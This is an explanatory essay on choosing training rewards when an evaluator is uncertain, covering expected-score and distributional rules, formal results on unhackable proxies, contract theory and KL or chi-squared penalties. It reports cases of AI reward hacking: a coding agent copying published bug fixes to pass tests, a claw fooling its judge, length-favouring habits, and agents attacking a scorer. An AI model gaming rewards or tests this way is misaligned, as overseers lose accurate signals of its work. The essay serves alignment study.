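# Choosing Rewards When the Evaluator Is Uncertain: How to Train an Agent Without Being Gamed by It

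## What has to be decided when uncertain scores become rewards?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by trial and error. Each attempt at a task receives a numerical grade, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make attempts with high rewards more common. Games provide a ready-made reward, since an Atari game keeps a running score and a board game ends with a winner. Most useful work has no built-in score, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes of tasks ranging from answering emails to running a business. Somebody has to judge the work, and the judge will often be unsure, because the work takes too long to check or because nobody knows exactly what the user wanted. Training still requires a single number, so some rule has to turn the judge's uncertainty into one. The choice of rule affects whether the system learns to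 do good work or only work that scores well.

### One step of training

In economics, a principal sets the terms of a job and wants it done well, and an agent does the job. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* draws a parallel with AI, where the problem is also how to get one party to pursue another's aims. In AI training, the principal is usually a company or a research team, and the agent is the model it trains. A third party, the evaluator, grades the agent's work for the principal. The evaluator may be a person, another model or a panel.

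The comparison with employment is limited because an employee arrives with their own wants, whereas a model's tendencies come largely from the rewards themselves. The simplest assumption is that the agent ends up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Training often stops short of that, so we can use the assumption to predict which way a reward will push the model, but not how far.

Suppose, then, that a user asks a model to speed up a slow program. The model writes an answer, which counts as its action, *a*. The action has a true value *V(a)*, which is how good the answer really is for the principal, here on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody can read *V(a)* off the page. The evaluator examines the answer, perhaps runs the program, and arrives at a score distribution *D(a)*: a list of the true values that the answer might have, with a probability for each. A reward rule *f* converts the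 distribution into a single number,

*R(a) = f(D(a))*,

and the training procedure uses that number for the update. It compares *R(a)* with what other answers to such requests have earned and shifts the model's internal parameters a little, so that better-paid answers become likelier next time. *V(a)* affects the update only through the evaluator's opinion of it.

The model could give a plain answer, making a small, familiar change that speeds the program up somewhat. The evaluator has seen hundreds of changes like it and is certain that it is worth 6. Or the model could give an ambitious answer and rewrite the core of the program, which is worth 9 if the rewrite is sound and 1 if it has a hidden fault. After all the checking it has time for, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.7 to the rewrite being sound and 0.3 to it having a hidden fault. Four possible reward rules would give these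 answers the following rewards.

| Reward rule | Plain answer | Ambitious answer | The agent learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the distribution | 6 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 | the ambitious answer |
| Lowest value that the evaluator thinks possible | 6 | 1 | the plain answer |
| Ten times the chance of a value of 5 or more | 10 | 7 | the plain answer |
| Ten times the chance of a value of 8 or more | 0 | 7 | the ambitious answer |

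The answers and the evaluator's beliefs are the same in every row, and only the rule differs. Using the mean gives the expected-score reward. The other rules give distributional rewards, which depend on something besides the mean. Using the lowest possible value also gives a pessimistic reward, because the reward falls as the evaluator becomes less sure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested that several reward functions together might be harder to cheat than one. It listed averages, minimums and quantiles as ways to combine them, but did not choose among them. The table does not show which answer the principal should want.

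### Gaming the reward

A reward rule can strike the wrong balance between caution and ambition. It can also encourage reward hacking, or gaming the reward, which means earning high reward through behaviour that the principal would not value if they saw it clearly. Suppose a manager notices that offices get cleaner when the cleaners use more bleach, and starts to pay them for each bottle they use. A cleaner then earns most by pouring bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues give this example with a robot, but the same problem arises with a human cleaner.

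The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a language model was given software projects with known bugs and rewarded when its repair passed a set of tests. Some agents got hold of the fix that the project's programmers had already published and built a patch from it, which passed the tests. The developers had wanted the model to work out a repair from the bug report, and passing the tests was no evidence that it had done so.

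*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases by where the fault lies. In some, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the scoring rules but misses their purpose. In others, the reward is reasonable, but a flaw in the training environment lets the agent bypass the task. The boundary is fuzzy. With the borrowed bug fixes, for example, the developers could either block access to the published fix or stop rewarding patches that copy it. A better reward rule helps with the second remedy but doesn't fix flaws in the environment.

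An agent can exploit its evaluator's mistakes without planning to deceive it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early experiment in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. The claw hovered in front of the ball, the human judge thought it had grabbed it, and the training procedure reinforced the behaviour. Rogero says that simple algorithms find such behaviour more or less by accident. Language models can acquire habits in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model, a second model that stands in for human raters, associates length with quality.

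The principal would instead like the reward rule to be incentive-compatible, meaning that the agent gets the most reward by doing, or honestly reporting, what the principal wants. When one child cuts a cake and the other picks first, the first child does best by cutting evenly, and no parent has to measure the slices. The cleaning contract would come closer to this if the manager based payment on a thorough inspection. For the coding model, an incentive-compatible rule would give the most reward for a repair that the model had worked out itself, but someone would have to be able to tell whether it had. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) argues formally that imperfect rewards usually leave some room for gaming, so in practice incentive compatibility holds only under assumptions about what the agent can do and what the evaluator can see.

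The problem has become urgent in 2026. In a September report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, Rogero finds no remedy yet that holds up as models become more capable, and warns that coding agents are starting to become too capable for the checkers that grade them. A month earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that a cyberattack by AI agents during a test "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

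### Christiano's reward engineering

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, posed roughly this question in a series of blog posts. Following Daniel Dewey, he calls it the reward engineering problem. He makes the generous assumption that the evaluator is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions, then asks how it should grade the agent's behaviour so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too. The evaluator could score the behaviour directly, demonstrate the task and reward the agent for imitation, or let an algorithm infer the goal from demonstrations. Christiano finds serious problems with all three. For instance, training with an inferred reward still requires grading the agent's behaviour, so most of the difficulties of direct scoring return.

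In a further post he reduces the problem to a single action. An overseer, who is both principal and evaluator, computes *R(a)* for that action alone. Ordinarily, a programmer would instead write a fast general formula, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Judging one action is easier than writing a formula for all of them, and every difficulty that arises with one action also arises in a long sequence.

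An action may have effects decades later, and an agent can't learn if it has to wait that long for each reward. So the overseer has to base the reward on a forecast of the consequences and a judgement of how good they would be. The overseer may carry out the action first and watch its short-run effects, but has to predict the rest. Training therefore involves a probability distribution over consequences, even when the overseer knows exactly what they want. A later training method, which the researcher David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025), also relies on prediction. It rewards each step separately, based on a human's forward-looking judgement of whether the plan is good.

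Human judgements are also inconsistent, so Christiano would ask overseers to compare two actions instead of scoring one. When an overseer is unsure what counts as good, Christiano proposes using a fixed unit of value, such as a dollar in the user's account, to put different views on one scale.

Other difficulties lie more in learning from the reward than in defining it. One decision may be worth a cent to the user and the next $10,000. If high-stakes decisions are rare, the training procedure can sample them more often and shrink their rewards in proportion, which leaves their total weight unchanged. In many tasks, almost everything the agent might try is worthless. For example, nearly any random string of characters is a useless email. Partial credit and demonstrations help with this. Christiano would use them as hints and phase them out during training, so that the reward itself doesn't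 change.

Finally, a reward that accounts for all of this will be complicated and slow to compute, and it still won't capture the overseer's preferences perfectly. Christiano suggests that the reward may only need to capture them as far as the agent can tell, meaning that when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one the overseer would prefer. The agent then couldn't deliberately exploit the remaining errors, because it couldn't foresee them.

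### What the evaluator is unsure about

The evaluator in the speed-up example could have assigned a probability of 0.3 to a bad outcome for several reasons. It may be unsure about facts, such as whether the rewritten program still works when a thousand people use it at once. A longer test would settle that, but a training run produces far more outputs than anyone can test at length. Amodei and colleagues describe the usual compromise, in which the principal would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the cleaned office for a few hours, but settles for checking whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

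Now suppose the rewrite certainly works but makes the program much harder to read. A user who cares only about speed would score it 9, while one whose colleagues have to maintain the program might score it 1. This is uncertainty about values, and no test of the program will reduce it. Asking the user might, although people often haven't made up their minds about such things.

Judges are also inconsistent, and the same person may give the same answer a 7 in the morning and a 5 in the afternoon without having learned anything in between. This noise does the most harm when the real differences are small. Christiano imagines an overseer who wants to know how a cup of coffee affects Alice. The overseer estimates how happy she will be in a year with the coffee and without it, then subtracts one estimate from the other. The errors in the two estimates are much larger than any effect of the coffee.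 Averaging many scores reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the scores share, such as those caused by a preference for long answers.

If a panel of ten judges gives a program seven 9s and three 1s, the judges may disagree about whether the program works or about what the user wants, or some of them may have marked carelessly. In the last case, the spread of marks exaggerates the real doubt, since many noisy marks can together give a close estimate of the program's value. The principal would respond to the first case with a longer test, to the second with a question to the user, and to the third with another round of marking, but a reward rule that takes only the distribution of marks as its input treats all three alike.

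### What the agent knows and the evaluator does not

Christiano regards the difficulties on his list as the straightforward part. He sets aside harder problems, including informed oversight, which is the problem of giving the evaluator everything the agent knows about how good its action is. In his example, a model has to paint an original picture. The model can copy one existing painting with a few changes, but an evaluator would have to compare the result with every existing painting to rule out copying. The decisive evidence is in the computation that produced the picture, and even a cleverer evaluator sees only the picture. The coding model that fetched a published fix had the same advantage over tests that examined only the finished patch.

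This kind of information is the agent's private information. Calling it knowledge means only that something in the model's computation is relevant to the value of its work. The word may fit more literally in some cases, and *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* calls for research on models that game their rewards and know that they do.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains when an agent's private information does no harm. The evaluator rewards the agent according to its own estimate of the work's true value. If the agent cannot predict whether the evaluator will overrate or underrate the work, the estimate is "efficient relative to the agent", and maximising it is the same as maximising the true value from the agent's perspective. An agent that can predict the direction of the error can look for work that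 the evaluator overrates.

A reader of Christiano's posts asked why the overseer could not give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer with this policy would never benefit from them. The overseer could instead approve an action because similar ones have turned out well, but he concedes that this reasoning reintroduces the danger. In the speed-up example, an evaluator that marks down every rewrite it cannot vouch for will train a model that never offers one, which loses the seven in ten that were sound. An evaluator that trusts rewrites because similar ones have worked will keep those seven, but it will also reward a faulty rewrite that looks just like them.

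## Can any imperfect reward be safe from gaming?

The principal can rarely reward true value directly, so the agent trains on a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for it. Every reward computed from an unsure evaluator's scores is a proxy. A safe proxy could leave some things out but would never steer the agent the wrong way. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this condition formally and prove that almost no proxies meet it. This is the formal argument mentioned earlier that imperfect rewards usually leave room for gaming.

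### Why almost no proxy is unhackable

The definition compares whole policies. A policy gives, for every situation, the probability with which the agent takes each action. Let *T(π)* be the average true reward of a policy π, and *P(π)* its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*T(π) < T(π′)* and *P(π) > P(π′)*.

A proxy reward is hackable if moving the agent from some policy π′ to another policy π during training would raise the proxy reward while making the work worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, though it may still give two policies the same reward when one of them is better.

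A constant reward is unhackable, but the agent can learn nothing from it. A reward that puts all policies in the same order as the true reward is also unhackable, but it isn't imperfect in any way that matters here. The theorem is that when the agent may adopt any stochastic policy, meaning one that can randomise, no other proxy is unhackable. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

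Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the kitchen, both or neither. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0.5 for the kitchen. If the robot never randomises, it has four policies, and switching from one to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Now let it clean the attic with probability *p* and the kitchen with probability *q*. On average, the true reward is *p + q* and the proxy is *p + 0.5q*. With both probabilities at 0.5, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is 0.75. If the robot shifts to *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.2, the proxy rises to 0.8 and the true reward falls to 0.9.

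The proof extends this example. A policy's average total reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts (how often it performs each action in each situation), with each count multiplied by the reward for that action. In the example, *p* and *q* are the visit counts. Policies with equal true reward therefore lie on a straight line, or on a flat surface when there are more than two counts, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two lines through a policy have different slopes, there is a wedge between them where the proxy reward is higher and the true reward is lower. An agent that can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction can move into that wedge. There is no wedge only if the lines are identical. Because the sums are linear, lines that match around one policy match everywhere, so the proxy then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

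The argument needs only a small patch of policies with room to move in every direction. Ruling out all policies with a low proxy reward doesn't help, because the policies near the top still contain such a patch. So do policies that randomise only a little. A finite list of policies can escape the argument, because it may contain no pair in which the policy with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists, although a list of only two policies is too short, because a proxy that ties them is constant. Finding a safe proxy still takes care. If a robot can clean three rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each room equally is safe. If the third room is worth 3, equal rewards favour cleaning the first two, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the third alone. A language model samples its answers, and training shifts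 the probabilities in small steps, so it resembles a robot that randomises more than one choosing from a finite list.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the reversal. A proxy for washing dishes also counts as hackable because it gives no credit to an agent that solves climate change instead. A hackable proxy could therefore go wrong, but the theorem doesn't show how likely that is. The theorem also concerns average rewards, so an evaluator's random errors do no harm if they cancel out for every action. Errors whose average varies with the agent's behaviour can make the proxy rank policies differently from the true reward.

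### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists had found a related problem with employees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, teachers whose pay depends on standardised test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving.

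For example, a teacher might have ten hours to divide between test preparation and problem-solving. Pupils' gain from each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the early hours help most. The school and the teacher both value the two gains equally, but a bonus for test results makes the teacher give more weight to test preparation.

| Weight of test results for the teacher | Hours on test preparation | Hours on problem-solving | Test gain | Total gain |
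|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as problem-solving (no bonus) | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Double | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Triple | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

As the bonus increases, test results improve but the pupils' total gain falls. A fixed salary works best here because the teacher cares about the pupils and will work ten hours anyway. With a less willing worker, the principal would have to accept some distortion to get any effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for self-driving cars. If a developer can reward speed accurately but courtesy to other drivers only unreliably, a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving. For an AI agent, the counterpart of the teacher's concern for pupils is whatever good behaviour the model had before this round of training.

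Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint from March, claim that this result makes reward hacking inevitable for any optimised AI agent. They start from five axioms, which they consider undeniable:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
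- The agent's resources are finite.
- Each pair of tools that work together adds further qualities to check.

The model then adds an assumption about behaviour. The agent acts partly on the evaluation, with weight λ, and partly on the principal's real aims, with weight 1 − λ. For a measured quality that matters to the principal by *w* and earns reward at rate *r*, the distortion index is

*D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)*.

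For an unmeasured quality, *D* is 1 − λ. The teacher's double weight corresponds to λ = 0.5 and *r = w* = 1, which gives an index of 1 for test preparation and 0.5 for problem-solving. Raising *r* to 2 increases the index for test preparation to 1.5 and leaves problem-solving at 0.5, which produces the triple weight. Wang and Huang suggest computing the index before deployment to find out which qualities an agent will neglect. Developers can do this because they can inspect a reward model in advance, whereas employers can't inspect the effects of a bonus scheme before introducing it.

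Within this model, they prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality. If both the agent's plan and the ideal plan give every quality some effort, the agent puts in strictly less than the ideal, and the principal is worse off as a result. Their other uses of the index are weaker. A higher index means more effort only if the qualities matter equally and are equally easy to improve. They also claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but the teacher example contradicts this. With *r* = 0.8, the index for test preparation is 0.9, yet the teacher spends about 7.6 hours on it instead of the ideal 5, because the index for problem-solving is even lower.

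The claim that distortion is inevitable also depends on an assumption beyond the axioms, that some qualities earn no reward. This is often realistic, but it does not follow from finite evaluation alone. An agent trained on a single overall mark would divide its effort ideally if that mark equalled the true value. A school that could pay for the total gain in the table would get five hours of each. Wang and Huang reply to a version of this objection that a single score controls the agent in only one direction. In their own model, however, the principal's objective is a single weighted sum, so one direction is enough if it is the right one.

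Wang and Huang also use the axiom about tools to prove that coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. For example, if every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create 10 + 45 = 55 qualities to check and a hundred create 5,050. A team that checks five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang also say that the distortion grows without limit, but that would require a proof that lower coverage always means more distortion, which their main result doesn't supply. They offer only an intuition for the claim that better coverage and better-internalised aims reinforce each other.

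*Choosing Rewards When the Evaluator Is Uncertain* presents its final two claims as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent may start putting effort into making its work harder to assess. The second is that past that point, a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off. The preprint contains no experiments, but it proposes one that would give the same model more tools and test whether the qualities of its work that nobody checks get worse.

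### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare writing a better reward to writing a complete contract, the economic ideal that fixes the agent's pay for every action in every possible circumstance. They argue that real contracts almost never achieve this and that rewards fail for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, some outcomes are too hard to check, and some requirements are impossible to describe precisely. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

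Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Suppose a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it because breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. A robot rewarded on the same terms knocks the vase over. Christiano proposes an evaluator that judges each action after seeing it. Such an evaluator can fill some gaps as a court does, but only the ones it notices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need agents that can consult outside norms for themselves.

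Another remedy from economics is to sell the firm to the agent. An agent who pays a fixed sum up front and keeps all the profit has a strong incentive to run the firm well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI the true human objective. A company could apply the idea partially by training a photo-tagging system partly on wider business results, such as advertising revenue or bad publicity. Those results would reflect the harm from an offensive tag that a narrow accuracy score missed.

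Giving the agent a share of the results also helps when the principal doesn't know everything the agent might do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Neither side minds risk, and the agent can never owe the principal money. Under these assumptions the best contract is linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of the output.

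Suppose the agent's share is a fifth, and the principal knows of an action that would leave the agent 200 after its costs. The agent will choose a different action only if that also leaves it at least 200. Its pay is therefore at least 200, and the principal's four fifths come to at least 800, whatever the agent does. A bonus for reaching a target aligns the agent's interests with the principal's less closely. Under the rule that rewards the chance of a value of 5 or more, an agent that can reliably produce work worth exactly 5 has no reason to do better.

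Carroll compared only fixed contracts. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can improve the guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts, whenever the best single one gives the agent some share. Randomising helps only if the principal believes it protects against the unknown actions.

A reward equal to the expected true value is also linear, so Carroll's result gives it some support. But Carroll's principal divides real output, whereas an evaluator's score may be wrong. Carroll also assumes that no action can severely harm the principal, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that yields 3,000 half the time and loses a million otherwise. It gets a fifth of the 3,000 and bears none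 of the loss, so it earns 300 on average, more than the 200 from the safe action. A training reward can be negative, so in principle the agent could bear its share of the loss, but only if the evaluator recognised the harm. AISI treats the best trade-off between preventing such harm and keeping the agent useful as an open problem.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Skalse and colleagues conclude that unless principals give up on optimising rewards, they have to prevent gaming by limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how strongly training optimises the reward. A common approach keeps the agent close to a reference policy that the principal already trusts, such as the language model before reward training.

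A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does this by sampling. It might draw many answers from the reference policy, keep the 10% with the highest proxy scores, and give one of those at random. No answer is then more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 answers, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000, however bad the proxy is. The reference policy's disasters must still be rare enough for a tenfold increase to be tolerable, and the agent can't give better answers than the best ones the reference policy already produces.

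Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model scores the answers, the standard penalty is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures, on an average logarithmic scale, how much more likely the trained policy's answers are under that policy than under the reference policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and *B*, no answer can become more than exp(*B*/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is about 20 times when *B*/β is 3. The quantilizer's argument about disasters then applies here too. Without a bound on the reward, a single wildly overrated answer could receive most of the probability.

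These caps limit how much worse things can get, but they don't show that training makes the work better. For training to improve the work, the proxy has to carry some information about true value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation, *r*, across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Elsewhere the two may diverge without limit. They count training as reward hacking when it leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

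In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The principal wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Trained on speed alone, the cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, and the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation that justified using speed as a proxy did not cover this case.

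Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let *x* be the proxy's improvement over the reference policy. Measure both improvements in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

*true improvement ≥ (x − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r*.

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the new policy's visit frequency for each situation and action divided by the reference policy's, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's visits. With *r* = 0.8, *x* = 1 and a divergence of 2, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.19 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

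The bound holds only if the correlation under the reference policy is known and the agent never does anything the reference policy never does. The divergence must also cover both the situations the agent reaches and its choices in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts weight on saving insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes choices close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on the choices alone can guarantee an improvement in general. The two ways of measuring divergence differ for agents that work through many steps, but are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt.

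The chi-squared penalty also reacts more strongly to rare behaviour. When an action becomes 1,000 times as likely, it contributes about 7 (the logarithm of 1,000) to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average.

In the diabetes simulation, training without a penalty cut the true reward from −72.6 to −599 (in thousands). The usual KL penalty on choices held it at −73.4, while a chi-squared penalty on situations and choices raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The two penalties differed much less for the language model, where a larger reward model stood in for true value. The score was 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The difference between the penalties is within the variation across KL runs. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the penalty strength that gave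 the best true reward, but a principal who can't see the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation, a form of pessimism. In the same units, their bound is

*true improvement ≥ rx − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − x²)*.

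In the example with a divergence of 2, this guarantees 0.20 instead of 0.19. The two bounds turn positive at exactly the same divergence, so the new one can guarantee a larger improvement but doesn't certify any that the old one missed. In five simulated environments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It has the same weakness, though, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be where the reference policy never goes. A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so it formally meets the condition, but a truly new kind of answer makes the divergence enormous and the guarantee worthless. In the speed-up example, a reference policy that hardly ever rewrites a program's core provides no assurance about an agent that does so often.

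Keeping the agent close to the reference policy also preserves that policy's faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the replies at 1 and 2. If the rewards equal these values and the penalty weight β is 1, the share of neutral replies rises only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 would raise it to 69%, and the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. Exaggerating the user's preference helps here because it offsets the penalty's pull toward the reference policy.

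Wang and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the principal first commits to a reward between 0 and *B* and the model then responds with the best policy under the KL penalty. They prove that the optimal reward is *B* for every answer that the user values above a certain threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The optimal threshold equals the average value that the user ends up getting. Bounding the reward also keeps the model's KL divergence from the reference policy within a constant multiple of *B*/β.

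Carroll's principal does best with a linear reward because the agent may have actions that the principal has never thought of. Wang and colleagues assume that the principal knows both how the model will respond and how much the user values each answer, so a threshold works best. In practice a learned reward model estimates that value, and if it slightly overrates long answers, a poor long answer can cross the threshold and receive the full *B*. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve, which makes such errors less harmful. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as those from the unshaped reward in about 67% of comparisons.

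## When is the expected score the right reward?

In Carroll's model, the principal does best by paying the agent a fixed share of the output. An evaluator who can't be sure of the output can reward the agent for its average value instead, which gives the expected-score reward. If the evaluator's probabilities are accurate and the agent knows no more than the evaluator, an agent that maximises this reward also picks the action with the highest expected true value. When the agent knows more, it can earn reward for work it knows is bad.

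### The basic case

Let *I* stand for everything the evaluator knows about an answer when it sets the reward, including the results of any tests. The expected-score reward is *R(a) = E[V(a) | I]*, the average true value of the answer given that information. The agent has to choose before it sees the reward. If *K* stands for what the agent knows at that point, the reward it can expect from an action is

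*E[R(a) | K] = E[ E[V(a) | I] | K ] = E[V(a) | K]*.

The second step is the law of iterated expectations. If someone's probabilities are right, the average of their possible revised estimates after seeing new evidence equals their current estimate. This step requires *I* to include everything in *K*. The agent's expected reward for each action then equals the true value it expects from that action, so both rank the actions the same way.

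In the speed-up example, the rewrite (worth 9 with probability 0.7, otherwise 1) has an expected score of 6.6, compared with 6 for the plain answer. Suppose the evaluator plans a further test that every sound rewrite passes and half of the faulty ones fail. The rewrite passes with probability 0.85. A pass raises the chance that it is sound to 0.82 and its expected score to about 7.6, while a failure lowers its expected score to 1. An agent that can't foresee the result still expects 0.85 × 7.6 + 0.15 × 1, which is about 6.6, so the extra test doesn't change its choice between the two answers.

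The probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the rewrites the evaluator gives a 0.7 chance of being sound are sound. If only half are, these rewrites receive a reward of 6.6 but are worth 5 on average, and the agent learns to produce them instead of the plain answer, which is worth 6.

The values also have to reflect how the principal feels about risk. A principal who prefers a guaranteed 6 to a gamble averaging 6.6 has probably set the value of a faulty rewrite too high. If a hidden fault could take down the company's website, a faulty rewrite might be worth −2 instead of 1, and the gamble's average would fall to 5.7. Economists call a scale that accounts for risk in this way a utility function, and a reward rule that uses one needs no extra caution about risk. Finding a common unit for different views of what is good is a separate problem.

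Rewards that increase with the expected score all work equally well only if the evaluator learns nothing after the agent has chosen. Suppose the reward is the square of the expected score, and the agent can choose a plain answer that scores 6 or a rewrite that scores 9 if it is sound and 1 if it is not. The rewrite has a 0.6 chance of being sound, so its expected score is 5.8. If the evaluator finds out whether the rewrite is sound before giving the reward, the reward is 81 or 1, which averages 49. The plain answer's reward is 36, so the agent would choose the rewrite even though its expected score is lower. The only rewards that rule out such cases are the expected score multiplied by a positive constant, plus any constant.

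### Sampled scores, most likely scores and pass marks

Developers often use something close to the expected score but simpler to obtain. The differences are clearest when we compare the rewrite that is 60% likely to be sound with the original.

| Reward | Plain answer | Rewrite, 70% likely sound | Rewrite, 60% likely sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 6 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| One score sampled from the distribution | 6 | 9 or 1, averaging 6.6 | 9 or 1, averaging 5.8 |
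| Most likely score | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of a value of 5 or more | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a value of 8 or more | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A sampled score has the same average as the expected score, so in principle it gives the agent the same incentives, because training normally aims to maximize average reward. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the standard objective as the average reward over prompts and answers, minus the KL penalty. But sampling adds noise. The sampled score of the original rewrite has a standard deviation of about 3.7, while its advantage over the plain answer is only 0.6, so it takes about 150 gradings for that advantage to reach twice the standard error.

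Sampling is common with language-model judges because each verdict they write is a sample. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. The judge reads the answer and one criterion and writes True or False, and the agent gets the criterion's weight if the verdict is True. If the weight is 10 and the judge writes True 70% of the time, the agent gets either 10 or 0. Using the expected score as the reward would give it 7 each time.

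Rewarding the most likely score, or mode, creates different incentives. The original rewrite gets 9 and the plain answer gets 6, which happens to favour the better answer. The less reliable rewrite also gets 9, although it is worth less on average than the plain answer. A rewrite must be at least 62.5% likely to be sound to be worth 6 on average, but the mode gives it 9 whenever that chance is above 50%. Rewarding the mode can also make the agent too cautious. If the plain answer were worth only 4, a rewrite with a 45% chance of being sound would be better on average, at 4.6, but its reward would be 1, its most likely score.

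A pass mark suits work that is either acceptable or not. If a proof is worth 1 when valid and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the chance that it passes. When quality varies by degree, a pass mark treats all work above it as equal, and likewise all work below it. A pass mark also affects what the agent would want the evaluator to find out.

### How well do judges' average scores work?

A language-model judge assigns a probability to each possible next word, or digit of a score, and picks one. Anyone who can see these probabilities can calculate the mean score, often called the soft score. The hard score is the mode, which the judge gives when it always writes its most likely answer.

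*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean and the mode of judges' scores on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Across four judges and several ways of asking, the mean matched people's choices more often than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first, using the mean instead of the mode raised its accuracy on one of the two test sets from 84% to 88%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

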